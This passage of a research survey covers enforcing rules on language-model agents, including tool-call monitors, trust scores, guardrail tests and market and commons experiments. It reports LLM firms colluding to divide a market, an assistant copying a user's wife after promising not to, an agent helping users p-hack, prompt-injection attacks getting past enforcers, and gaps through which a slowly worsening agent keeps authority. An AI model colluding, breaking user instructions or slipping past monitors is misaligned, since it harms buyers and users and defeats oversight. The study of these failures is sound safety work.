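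When a rule has zero checkability, *p* equals *f*, and an agent is as likely to be punished if it complies as if it cheats. The left side of the condition is then zero whatever the value of *S*, so no penalty can deter. For example, an inspector who cannot judge whether a tablet's condition is "good", and so rejects a quarter of all listings at random, gives sellers no reason to describe their goods honestly. If *f* is greater than *p*, a bigger penalty makes cheating more attractive.

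The last column matters for trust because honest agents can leave. Suppose an honest seller makes $2 on each deal. At a false-accusation rate of *f* = 0.05, it will stay only if the penalty is at most $40, but deterring cheats takes $50. No penalty can both deter cheats and keep the honest seller, so the operator has to improve detection or reduce false accusations.

Penalties are also limited by what an agent can lose. A seller's agent with a $20 deposit and a disposable identity can lose no more than $20, so at the same false accusation rate the enforcer would have to catch at least 55% of violations to deter them. Better detection costs money. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi treat the choice of monitors as an optimisation problem, in which the system's designer decides which to deploy based on their cost and the norms that need checking.

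An average for *p* is also misleading if agents can choose how to cheat. Alechina and colleagues' camera never catches drivers at 70 mph, so no fine will slow them down, even if the camera catches everyone at 80.

Deterrence assumes that somebody weighs the gain from cheating against the expected penalty. An agent's owner may do so, but it is less clear that a language model does when nobody has told it to cheat. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) relies on such incentives in simulated Cournot markets, where a controller imposes escalating sanctions when there is evidence of collusion but does not itself alter the agents' decisions.

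### How much enforcement adds to reliability

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how coverage and enforcement combine. Suppose each of *n* agents causes harm with probability *a*. The law and the enforcer's view cover a share *c* of harmful actions, and the enforcer stops a share *d* of those it covers. Each agent then causes harm with probability *a*(1 − *cd*), and the chance that none of them does is

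(1 − *a*(1 − *cd*))ⁿ.

With ten agents and *a* = 0.02, the chance of no harm is about 0.82 without enforcement. If *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.95, it rises to about 0.95. A perfect enforcer with the same coverage would raise it only to 0.96, whereas full coverage with the original enforcer would raise it to 0.99. In this example, effort is therefore better spent on closing gaps in the law's coverage than on reducing the enforcer's remaining errors. Penalties work instead by lowering *a*.

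The gain is larger in a bigger group, but so is the remaining risk. With 100 agents, the chance of no harm rises from 0.13 to 0.62, and a buyer might still find 0.62 too low.

The formula multiplies the agents' chances together, so it assumes that the harms they cause and the enforcer's misses are all independent. Agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake, and a shared enforcer can fail for all of them at once. Suppose the enforcer stops every covered harm 95% of the time and none the other 5%. It still stops 95% of covered harms on average, and the overall chance of no harm remains about 0.95, but during an outage that chance falls back to 0.82.

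That calculation assumes that agents behave the same way during an outage. Their behaviour may change if the failure is a loophole they can find, like the relabelling trick in Abdullah X's experiment. If *a* rises to 0.2 while the enforcer is down, the overall chance of no harm drops to about 0.92, and the chance of no harm during the outage is 0.11.

### Why agents that obey every rule can still fail together

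In the model, each harm also comes from one agent, but some harms have no single culprit. Shoham and Tennenholtz, who studied robots moving around a grid, warn that naive rules, such as requiring each robot to give way to the one on its right, quickly lead to deadlock. If four robots reach a crossroads at the same time from four directions, each has another on its right, so all four wait for ever. No robot has collided or broken the rule, so a monitor on each would report perfect compliance.

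Schneider's analysis helps explain why. Several monitors working together enforce only the conjunction of their separate rules. If every robot can follow its own rule while the group fails, better enforcement of those rules will not help. The robots also failed to meet a requirement to reach their destinations eventually, and a monitor cannot enforce that kind of requirement by halting them.

The law therefore has to guarantee progress. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law "useful" if an agent can always get from any important state to any other by some legal plan, whatever the other agents legally do. If a law is too loose, agents can block each other, and if it is too strict, they can't reach their own goals. Under one of their traffic laws, every robot follows a single winding path through the whole grid. The robots all reach their goals without colliding, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot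 may need about 10,000 moves to reach a neighbouring square. Another law for the same grid gets every robot to its goal within 400 time units, without the robots having to detect each other.

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand. They also proved that computing a useful law from a description of the agents is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of states an agent can be in. Checking a proposed law is much easier if it comes with plans that show it is useful.

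The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer has to find the law only once, before the system starts. The problem also becomes tractable under certain restrictions, for example, when an agent's state breaks down into separate components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. This probably doesn't describe language-model agents, since nobody can list their states, and the membership of an open market changes after its designer has finished.

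Deadlock is easy to notice. Harm in a market can be harder to detect, because agents may obey every rule and still produce an outcome that benefits them and harms everyone else. Suppose two sellers have no costs and the market price is 12 minus their total output. If each chooses its best output given the other's, both produce 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If both hold back to 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18, at the buyers' expense. A rule that checks one seller at a time would not catch this, because producing 3 units is legal and may have an innocent explanation.

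Several agents can also make disclosures that are harmless individually but together let someone infer what the policy was meant to protect, a problem covered in work that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite. For example, one agent might reveal the buyer's street and another the week she will be away. To catch this, an enforcer needs a record of everything the agents have disclosed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that privacy law and the lack of an authority that everyone trusts can prevent separate organisations from pooling their logs.

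## Tests and field reports of rule enforcement on language-model agents

Schneider's monitor has to see every relevant action and be able to stop it. With a language-model agent, a natural place for the monitor is the point where the model calls a tool. The model only produces text, which changes nothing outside the conversation until other software turns it into a payment, an email or a computer command. A monitor there can check each call before it runs.

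### One action through an enforcer

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language for writing such checks. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. The agent could pick a different Bob, so the user adds a rule:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The "trigger" is the event that activates the rule, "check" is the condition under which it applies (the exclamation mark means "not"), and "enforce" is the response. A transfer then goes through four steps:

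1. The model proposes a call to the transfer tool, with a recipient and an amount.
2. The enforcer intercepts the call and finds the rules that transfers trigger.
3. It runs each rule's check. Here, a short function tests whether the recipient is a verified family member.
4. If no rule applies, the transfer goes ahead. Otherwise the enforcer carries out the response, which in this case is to hold the transfer until the user approves or cancels it.

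A rule can also block an action by ending the task, or run a prescribed action instead, such as making a self-driving car stay farther behind the car ahead. The remaining option is to tell the model which rule it is about to break and let it plan again. This option relies on the model's judgement, much as a written rule does.

In *Governance-as-a-Service*, Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary (2025) built an enforcer whose last step is to log the time, the agent, the rule, the severity of the violation and the decision. In their sample entry, a writing agent gets a warning under a rule against phrases that fake compliance, such as a refusal placed before the forbidden advice.

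An operator could edit a log after it is written. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes an enforcer that signs a receipt identifying the exact version of every rule it applied, so an outside auditor can rerun the decision. The enforcer considers the agent's permissions, its owner's rules and the website's own description of what the action does, then applies the strictest verdict.

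Under Minsky and Ungureanu's law-governed interaction, each party's controller confirms that the other is under the same law. AgentSpec, by contrast, runs inside the agent operator's software, and others who deal with the agent cannot tell that it is there. It can protect the operator, but it gives a buyer no reason to rely on the seller's agent unless she can verify something like a signed receipt.

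### Tests on code, robots and tool calls

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on a programming agent with 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent refused some and tried to run a program for 422. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The rate was 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw it had been told to include.

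The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and found 58 of them harmless, or about one in six, including all 24 in the category on unsafe ways of loading stored data. The rules did worst on side channels, where a program leaks a secret through something like its running time, and flagged only 3 of 25 programs. Every instruction in this test was meant to be risky, so the test does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

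The household-robot test included both hazardous and safe tasks. In one hazardous task, the agent had to fill a mug and pour the water onto a laptop. In the safe counterpart, it had to pour the water onto a houseplant. Without rules, the agent carried out 79% of the hazardous tasks in the worst of the ten categories. With 12 rules, it carried out none in any category, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a third test, a simulated car obeyed the law on every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken a traffic law, crashed or got stuck.

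Later enforcers deal with problems that a check on a single call can miss. One is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent retrieves text, such as a web page, and follows instructions contained in it. The enforcer in *Runtime Policy Enforcement for MCP-Based LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhu and Li) labels data by its sensitivity and the reliability of its source, and tracks those labels from one step to the next. On a controlled set of four kinds of attack, it cut the attacks' success rate from 40% to 5%.

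An action can also become dangerous after the enforcer has approved it, such as when a person steps into a moving robot's path. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 trials of an enforcer that monitors a robot throughout its action. It intercepted 96% of unauthorised actions, but rival methods that check only beforehand did equally well at this. When conditions drifted during an action, the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 100% to 22% with continuous monitoring.

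### Tightening the limits on repeat violators

AgentSpec treats an agent's first violation and its fiftieth alike. Gaurav and colleagues give each agent a score, which they call a "trust factor", and use it to decide how strictly to respond. In one version of their formula, an agent that has taken *N* actions scores

*T* = 1 − (α*C* + β*W* + γ*M* + δ*S*) / *N*,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *C* counts violations of strict rules, *W* of advisory rules and *M* of rules about good practice. *S* adds up the severity of all violations, with recent ones counting more, and the Greek letters are weights.

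For trading, Gaurav and colleagues recommend α = 0.9 and δ = 0.6. Suppose an agent has made ten trades, two of which broke a strict rule, and *S* is 1.5. Its score is 1 − (0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 1.5)/10 = 0.73. After 20 more trades without a violation, *S* has faded almost to zero and the score has risen to about 0.94. An agent that breaks an advisory rule gets a notice if its score is high, a warning if it is moderate and a block if it is low.

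The score summarises an agent's record under the rules and does not measure anyone's trust. It also has the weakness that Ramchurn and colleagues describe, because an agent that returns under a new name starts again at 1. *Governance-as-a-Service* is also inconsistent about strict rules. In its main text, the enforcer blocks every violation of them, whatever the agent's score, but in its decision table a high-scoring agent receives only a warning. Under the table's version, an agent could build up a good record on small trades and then commit one large violation without being blocked.

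In a simulation with historical market data, agents running on three open models proposed 42 trades, and the enforcer blocked 33. All 33 broke the same rule, which limits any position to 5% of the portfolio. An enforcer that reduced orders to the limit might have let part of each trade through. Gaurav and colleagues state that the score lies between 0 and 1, but average scores in an essay-writing test ranged from 1.3 to 2.3, so it is unclear how the thresholds applied in that test.

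In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) studied how such a score should change what an agent may do. Their policy has six levels of authority. An agent moves up a level only after three good readings in a row, but loses authority at once if its score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. On 100 simulated traces with a sudden decline, this policy restricted the agent immediately, while a policy that required three readings to move the agent up or down took two steps longer.

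The policy can miss a slow decline in an agent's score. If the score falls from 0.70 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05, no single drop is large enough to trigger a restriction, and the agent keeps level-4 authority when its score supports only level 1. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, the policy restricted authority in only four traces. On average, agents held too much authority for 16 to 19 of the 20 steps in the decline phase, compared with about 10 under the policy that treats rises and falls alike. The scores were generated, not taken from real agents, but the flaw follows from the rule itself and would let an agent whose behaviour worsened gradually keep too much authority.

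### Enforcers that mark their own work

A test of rule enforcement is circular if it counts an action as a violation only when the action matches the enforcer's own rules. An enforcer that blocks every matching action will pass such a test even if the rules are bad. The test can still reveal bugs, such as calls that run before the check has finished, but it cannot show how many harmful actions the rules miss. For example, if agents attempt 100 harmful actions, the rules cover 60 and the enforcer stops 57, the measured success rate is 95%, although 43 harmful actions took effect.

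Gaurav and colleagues also ran their trading simulation without the enforcer. They describe those runs as perfectly compliant "by definition", because nothing was checking the agents. The recorded violations were therefore zero without the enforcer and 33 with it, so the comparison cannot show whether enforcement reduced violations.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, report that their enforcer intervened on 94.8% of policy-violating events while agents completed 86.9% of tasks. They measure conformance against the enforcer's own conditions and treat public security benchmarks as an optional comparison. The 94.8% figure is therefore evidence that the software mostly does what its designers specified. To learn how much harm the enforcer would prevent, a company would need to test it against a list of harms drawn up by someone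 else.

A milder form of circularity arises when designers write rules after seeing the test. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote their rules by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk, so the perfect household result shows that the language can express those rules but is weaker evidence about hazards nobody has listed. Gaurav and colleagues tried 100 inputs for each of three kinds of attack, and between 35% and 50% got past the enforcer. After they patched the rules, 10% to 20% of the same inputs got through, but new attacks might succeed more often.

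Testing on unseen cases helps. Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the cases and tried them on the rest, where they caught 87% of the risky programs. Some of the generated rules recognised only the files named in the examples. For the robot, one rule banned pouring altogether, so the houseplants would have gone without water. (The robot's headline figure is hard to interpret. *AgentSpec* gives 95.56% both as the share of risky cases stopped and as precision, the share of stopped cases that were risky, next to a recall of only 71%.)

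An enforcer's log, like a circular test, can miss problems that the rules don't cover. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) measured how far agents drifted from the behaviour originally authorised. It found drift in simulations of up to 1,000 steps and in a real agent framework, but the enforcer never triggered. For example, a shopping agent might gradually stop comparing sellers and buy everything from one of them. If each purchase stayed under the spending cap, the log would contain only approvals. The paper proposes a separate monitor that records the original behaviour and compares later actions with it.

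The more general solution is to let something other than the enforcer decide what counts as a violation. In Abdullah X's experiment with the restricted file, the simulated environment did this, which revealed the violations that the weaker guard had missed because its own standard allowed them.

### Switching the guardrails off

In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of enforcement by running the same agent with and without it. The agent, Fo, is a personal assistant that sends emails, shops and makes bookings. It consists of a language model and a "harness" (the software, instructions and context around the model). The harness includes guardrails that can hold or edit a message before Fo sends it. All the researchers work for Wajo, the company that makes Fo.

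One test placed a language-model assistant in a simulated world of businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines, and of people who write back. In 60 trap tasks, the assistant could easily do something the user had not agreed to, such as emailing a draft to a friend when the user had only asked what the friend might think of it. Each trap had matched controls in which one detail was different and acting was right, so an assistant could not score well by refusing everything. Another 104 tasks measured whether the assistant could complete errands. A second language model played the user and answered the assistant's questions. Each task ran three times in each configuration.

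| Measure | Guardrails off | Guardrails on | Paired difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap runs without a violation | 153 of 173 (88%) | 162 of 172 (94%) | +6.1 (−0.6 to +13.9) |
| Errands completed | 218 of 311 (70%) | 220 of 309 (71%) | +0.5 (−4.3 to +5.1) |
| Matched controls passed | 400 of 429 (93%) | 394 of 432 (91%) | −2.3 (−5.9 to +1.3) |
| User's replies per trap run | 0.77 | 0.82 | – |
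| User's replies per control run | 0.40 | 0.42 | – |

With guardrails, violations fell by half, from 20 to 10. If an assistant met ten such traps independently, its chance of avoiding any violation would rise from about 29% to 55%. But the interval for the difference just includes zero, so the data are also compatible with guardrails having no effect. Olieslagers and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because they had planned the comparison between Fo and plain models as their main test. They read every violation and classed five of those without guardrails as clear harms, and none of those with guardrails.

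Most of Fo's lead over plain models in this test came from better instructions and context, which an agent is free to ignore, rather than from enforced checks. Three models with the same tools and a one-sentence instruction completed 59% to 75% of trap runs without a violation. Adding the harness without its guardrails raised this to 88%.

One case shows why the checks may still be needed. The user told the assistant never to copy his wife, Noor, on emails to vendors, and a tile studio later copied her on its reply. In all three runs without guardrails, the assistant acknowledged the rule, saved it on Noor's contact card and then copied her anyway, while in all three runs with guardrails it left her off.

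With the guardrails on, the assistant still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, but a guardrail held each one while the assistant asked the user. Violations involving private details fell from 9 in 43 runs to 4 in 44, because a guardrail could remove a detail such as a relative's diagnosis and let the rest of the message through. The assistant acted as readily as before where no guardrail applied, such as when a thread invited it to accept a meeting for the user.

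This evaluation is less circular than the earlier ones, since the graders examined mailboxes and business records rather than the guardrails' own decisions. But the company that designed the guardrails also designed the traps and has an interest in the result. The simulated user made the wrong decision 11% of the time, and Olieslagers and colleagues excluded 32 runs in which a wrong decision changed the grade. Their "trust rate" is the share of trap runs without a violation. Nobody in the study reported trusting Fo or chose whether to hand it a task, so the figure is evidence about trustworthiness rather than trust.

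They also ran OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, in the same world. It completed 42% of the errands it shared with Fo and avoided violations in 74% of trap runs, compared with 71% and 94% for Fo. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of enforcement, because OpenClaw has its own prompts and fewer tools, with no list for tracking the user's open tasks, for example. In the tile studio case, OpenClaw left Noor off every time without any of Fo's guardrails.

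### Delay, false blocks and interruptions

Checking a rule takes negligible time for most agents. AgentSpec took about 1.4 milliseconds to load its rules and up to 2.8 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions, while the programming agent ran for 25 seconds on average. These figures exclude the slow responses, in which the enforcer waits for a person or prompts the model to reconsider. Gaurav and colleagues say their own system still needs latency tests.

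False blocks do more harm. The household robot failed about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. Olieslagers and colleagues cite a much worse case from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which a detector cut the success rate of attacks from 58% to 8% but also cut the share of tasks that agents solved when not under attack from 69% to 41%.

Some false blocks do not show up in completion rates. Fo's privacy guardrail removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates or the address of a property, in most of the messages it changed. These removals did not alter any grades, but some recipients did not get the information they needed. Another guardrail blocked access to the user's task list whenever an outsider was on the thread, so the assistant could not log a vendor's reply for follow-up.

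Tests full of traps also make false alarms look like a smaller share of all alarms than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful, and an enforcer holds 95% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones for the user's approval. Out of 10,000 calls, it will hold about 100 harmless ones and nine or ten harmful ones. Because the user would be right to approve more than nine in ten of these requests, they may well stop reading them.

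When a guardrail holds an action, safety depends on how the user responds. Fo's guardrails added few interruptions, about one extra reply in every 20 trap runs and one in every 50 control runs. The rest of the harness had already made the assistant ask many more questions, since the plain models drew only 0.23 to 0.50 replies per trap run. The count is rough because the simulated user replied to reports as well as questions. More importantly, the simulated user did not get tired of interruptions. Olieslagers and colleagues note that human participants in a study of Magentic-UI, a system that asks people to approve irreversible actions, found some of the requests excessive. If Fo's users began to approve messages out of habit, the guardrail would still hold the same emails but would stop fewer of them.

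### A report from an operator

Operators see how enforcement works with real users and over a longer period. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to analyse A/B tests, which compare results from users shown different versions of a product. The agent's language model chooses which analyses to run, but fixed code computes every number in its reports' tables and figures. The agent's tools reject invalid requests, such as those for dates outside the experiment, before producing any result.

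Under what Daley and colleagues call an "output contract", the system releases a report only if every required section has content and every table and figure links to the analysis that produced it. Otherwise, the model gets an error and must repair the report. In a controlled comparison on the three most-used kinds of report, the contract made corresponding sections more alike across repeated runs of the same prompt. This consistency helps people compare reports from different days, but consistent reports can still be wrong.

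When Meta connected the same agent to a question-and-answer forum, where no contract applied, the correctness of its answers "dropped meaningfully", as graded by a language model. Daley and colleagues call this the clearest evidence that the contract is responsible for the agent's accuracy. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because they do not say how large the drop was, and questions on a forum may be vaguer or harder than requests for a standard report. To separate these explanations, Meta would have to give the agent the same questions with and without the contract.

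Uncontrolled reports have this difficulty too, even when they contain more numbers. If an operator's log shows twice as many blocked actions as last year, the agents may have become worse, the rules stricter or the system busier. The log also omits whatever the enforcer failed to notice. Meta's agent has such a gap in its "skills", sets of instructions it loads when a task seems to need them. If it fails to load the right set, it does not follow those instructions, and nothing signals the omission.

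The contract also did not cover p-hacking, one of the most serious problems, which means searching through data until something looks statistically significant. In a number of sessions, the agent helped experimenters do this. It recommended leaving out unfavourable days, and some users asked it outright for any seven-day period with a significant result. A report based on such a search could pass every check, with each number correct and linked to its source, and still mislead whoever decides on the product launch. The agent makes p-hacking easier because it can run each extra comparison in seconds, without taking up an analyst's time.

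Meta now audits completed sessions for searches of this kind. The audit relies on distinguishing between exploring the data to find a fault and looking for a reason to launch, a difference an auditor cannot see from any single request. Daley and colleagues want launch decisions to rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration that the experimenter set before the test. An auditor can compare a decision with those commitments, so the rule is easier to check than a general ban on p-hacking.

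## Market and commons experiments with enforced, written and absent rules

An enforcer that blocks one agent's bad tool call may still fail when several agents profit from breaking a rule together. To test this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had the same pairs of language-model agents run competing firms with no rule, with a written rule and with an enforced law.

### How two firms can divide a market

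Each firm could make two products, A and B, up to a total of 100 units a round. One firm made A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The price of each product was $100 minus half the number of units the two firms produced between them.

If each firm chose its most profitable quantities given the other's, it would make about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Each product would sell for $63.33, and each firm would earn $1,444 a round. The study uses this outcome as its competitive benchmark. The firms can earn more by dividing the market, with each making 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other. Each firm then earns $1,800 a round, while the price rises 11% to $70 and buyers get 18% fewer units.

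The firms could not message each other, but each saw past prices, quantities and market shares. One firm could therefore notice that the other had left a product alone, and leave a different product alone in return. The study replicates a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, which found that language-model firms divided this market without any instruction to collude.

### From market data to a fine

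All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One regime added no rule. Another put a written rule in every round's prompt, which prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It warned that firms' decisions "may be monitored", but no penalty followed. In the enforced regime, a published law set out each firm's possible statuses and the permitted moves between them, and software applied it every round:

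1. The market publishes the firms' quantities, prices and market shares.
2. A detector with fixed thresholds looks for suspicious patterns, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output in step. If it finds one, it opens a case and attaches the evidence.
3. A program looks up the firm's status and requests a move that the law lists, for example from "active" to "warning".
4. A controller checks that the law permits the move, applies the consequence and logs it.
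5. A notice in both firms' prompts reports their current status.

A warning carries no fine. Fines take 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm must stop producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two clean rounds earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level, unless the market is still too concentrated.

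This law deters firms with fines, so the fines have to make dividing the market unprofitable. The lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, while a firm gains $356 by dividing the market. Division is therefore unprofitable if the enforcer fines more than about 56% of the rounds in which it occurs.

### What happened in the three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on two measures, concentration and specialisation, and on how far each exceeds the competitive benchmark. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared shares of a product's market, which is 0.5 if two firms split the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products. Each regime had 90 runs, 15 for each of six model pairings.

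| Models running the two firms | No rule | Written rule | Enforced law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast (both) | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini (both) | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (both) | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| Mean score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
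| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The enforced law lowered the mean score in all six pairings. Runs with the same models are not fully independent, so a second test treated each pairing as a single observation. Its p-value was 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairings. The written rule produced no reliable gain. Scores fell in four pairings and rose in two, with the largest rise for GPT-5 Mini. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as firms running on the same model, so mixing models did not by itself protect buyers.

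The written rule failed in the market experiment, but a detailed written rule eliminated violations in Abdullah X's file experiment. Sending a restricted file to another organisation is a single act that the rule clearly forbids, whereas dividing a market is a matter of degree and develops over many rounds. The notice prohibiting market division also contained an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit. The models and payoffs differed as well, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

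Under the enforced law, 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning, fine or suspension, and the first took effect around round 5 on average. The enforcer issued 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24. If the law had deterred collusion in advance, fines would have been rare, so many firms seem to have adjusted only after the enforcer caught them. Some did not adjust even then. By round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 in fines, faced a rate of 100% and still had no clean rounds.

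### Penalties or reminders?

The enforced regime also changed what the agents read. Each round, a firm received a notice with its status, any fines it had paid and how to recover, including the advice to "Diversify across commodities". The written rule was also in the prompt every round, but it included no warning that a firm's current behaviour was a problem. The improvement could therefore have come from the fines, the personal feedback or the advice on what to produce.

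Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied parts of the law while designing it, including the prominence of fines and the timing of credits, but they do not report the results. Separating the effects of penalties from those of reminders would take at least two more regimes, one that sends the same notices without deducting money and one that deducts the money without the advice.

They also tuned the law in pilot runs, discarding versions that failed to reduce severe collusion, but describe no similar search for a better version of the written prohibition. They fixed the law before the 90 runs, so the tuning does not invalidate the law's result, but they compared a law selected for its performance with a single draft of the prohibition.

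Knowing about a rule can change agents' behaviour even when enforcement stays the same. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power. The system capped every request at 30, but only some agents knew this. Among agents that needed less than 30, knowing the cap raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 when agents pursued their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 out of 256 when they pursued the group's. When the prompt also told agents that 30 was a maximum and that they should ask for no more than they needed, both numbers fell to zero. These effects are small, but they weaken the case that fines alone caused the Cournot result.

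### What the collusion score leaves out

The detector and the collusion score both rely on concentration and specialisation, so using the score to judge the enforcer is partly circular. It is less circular than counting the enforcer's own decisions, because the score also applies to runs without an enforcer. But firms learned from the notices what the enforcer was monitoring, and a firm could improve on both measures without making buyers better off.

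A market can also score as severely collusive when its prices are low. Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This split counts as severe under the study's thresholds, but with 85 units of each product on sale, the price would be $57.50, below the competitive benchmark.

Profits raise the same doubt. Without a rule, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run, about 27.6 times their joint profit in one competitive round. If runs lasted 28 rounds or more (Lin and colleagues' lasted 50), the firms earned less than they would have at the competitive benchmark. The enforced law clearly made markets less divided, but the reported results omit prices, so they do not show that buyers paid less.

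The study gives no rate of false accusations either. Its designers set the thresholds to keep them rare, but they had no independent record of which firms were colluding. A firm might concentrate on one product for a few rounds only because its prompt told it to explore different strategies. At the lowest rate, a fine would cost a firm earning the competitive profit about $506 of its $1,444. The most recent fine on the GPT-5 Mini firm was $1,442. If that was its whole profit for the round, the firm lost everything despite earning no more than the competitive profit. Average profits per run fell by 16% under the law, to $66,815, but the study does not separate the effect of fines from that of stronger competition.

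### Shared resources and laws that agents write

Firms that divide a market gain at buyers' expense, whereas agents that overuse a shared resource eventually harm themselves too. Piatti, Jin and colleagues studied this problem in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), using a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents shared a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they left each month doubled, up to that limit, so together they could take 50 tons a month indefinitely. The agents could talk to each other, but nothing enforced their agreements.

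The best model at the time, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most of the other models never did. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but one variation is still relevant to open systems. In it, an agent that sought only its own profit joined after three months, and the survival rate fell to 33.3%. In some runs the original members persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they had no other way to hold it to their agreement.

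Piatti and colleagues found that a written reminder significantly improved survival in this setting. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of the prompt, which told agents that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This gave agents the result of a calculation that many of them failed to make. A written rule may work well when agents fail through poor foresight, and less well when they gain by ignoring it, as in the Cournot market.

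*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used newer models and let the agents write their own enforced laws. The agents proposed short programs that could limit catches, impose penalties, move money or expel members. Software tested each program, the agents voted, and the approved laws ran automatically in every later round. Rehm compared this with groups that could only talk, using eight models and 40 runs per condition. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving.

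| Fish supply | Talk only | Enforced laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole run | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five agents | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance is uncertain because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. Rehm also had no groups that voted on rules without enforcing them, so any gain could come from agreeing on a rule rather than from enforcing it.

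When fish were scarce, the agents often rejected laws that might have saved the group. They frequently proposed expelling a member, which would have reduced demand, but these proposals passed only 1.6% of the time when the preview named the member who would be expelled. Rehm then showed voters different versions of one expulsion law. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named someone who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis.

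Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival in the poorest fishery from 2.5% to 15%, though the change was not statistically significant. Enforcement can make members keep to a catch limit, but it can't make up for a shortage of fish. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised survival to 27.5%, mainly because agents passed laws to share the reserve.

### The same agents under different institutions

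Rules can also change results when agents cannot break them. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four buyers and four sellers fixed values and costs and changed only how they traded. The traders achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central program matched sealed bids and offers, but only 56.4% when it paired them at random to bargain. Three other designs fell in between.

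Random pairing produced prices closest to the competitive level but left many worthwhile trades undone, so comparing prices alone would have missed this difference. The two posted-price designs were almost equally efficient, but buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them.

The best rules depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% with central matching but only 35.2% in a continuous auction, where agents arrived in random order and could accept or post offers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4% in that auction but 33.2% in bargaining.

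*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) found similar differences in teams working on a shared task. The study turned seven historical governments into workflows that set who plans, reviews and carries out the work. On 23 short tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements was 57 to 61 percentage points across three models, though one model's worst arrangement was a single agent with no institution. On 104 longer tasks, the gap was 8 to 12 points.

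No institution was best in every case. The one based on Tang China, in which a reviewer can send plans back, scored 88.2% with MiniMax M2.5 and 27.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Kimi K2.5, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps. An enforcer that blocks work until a condition is met could fail in the same way if the model cannot meet it. But Fei and colleagues ran each combination only once, so chance may explain some of the differences, and the tasks gave agents no particular reason to cheat.

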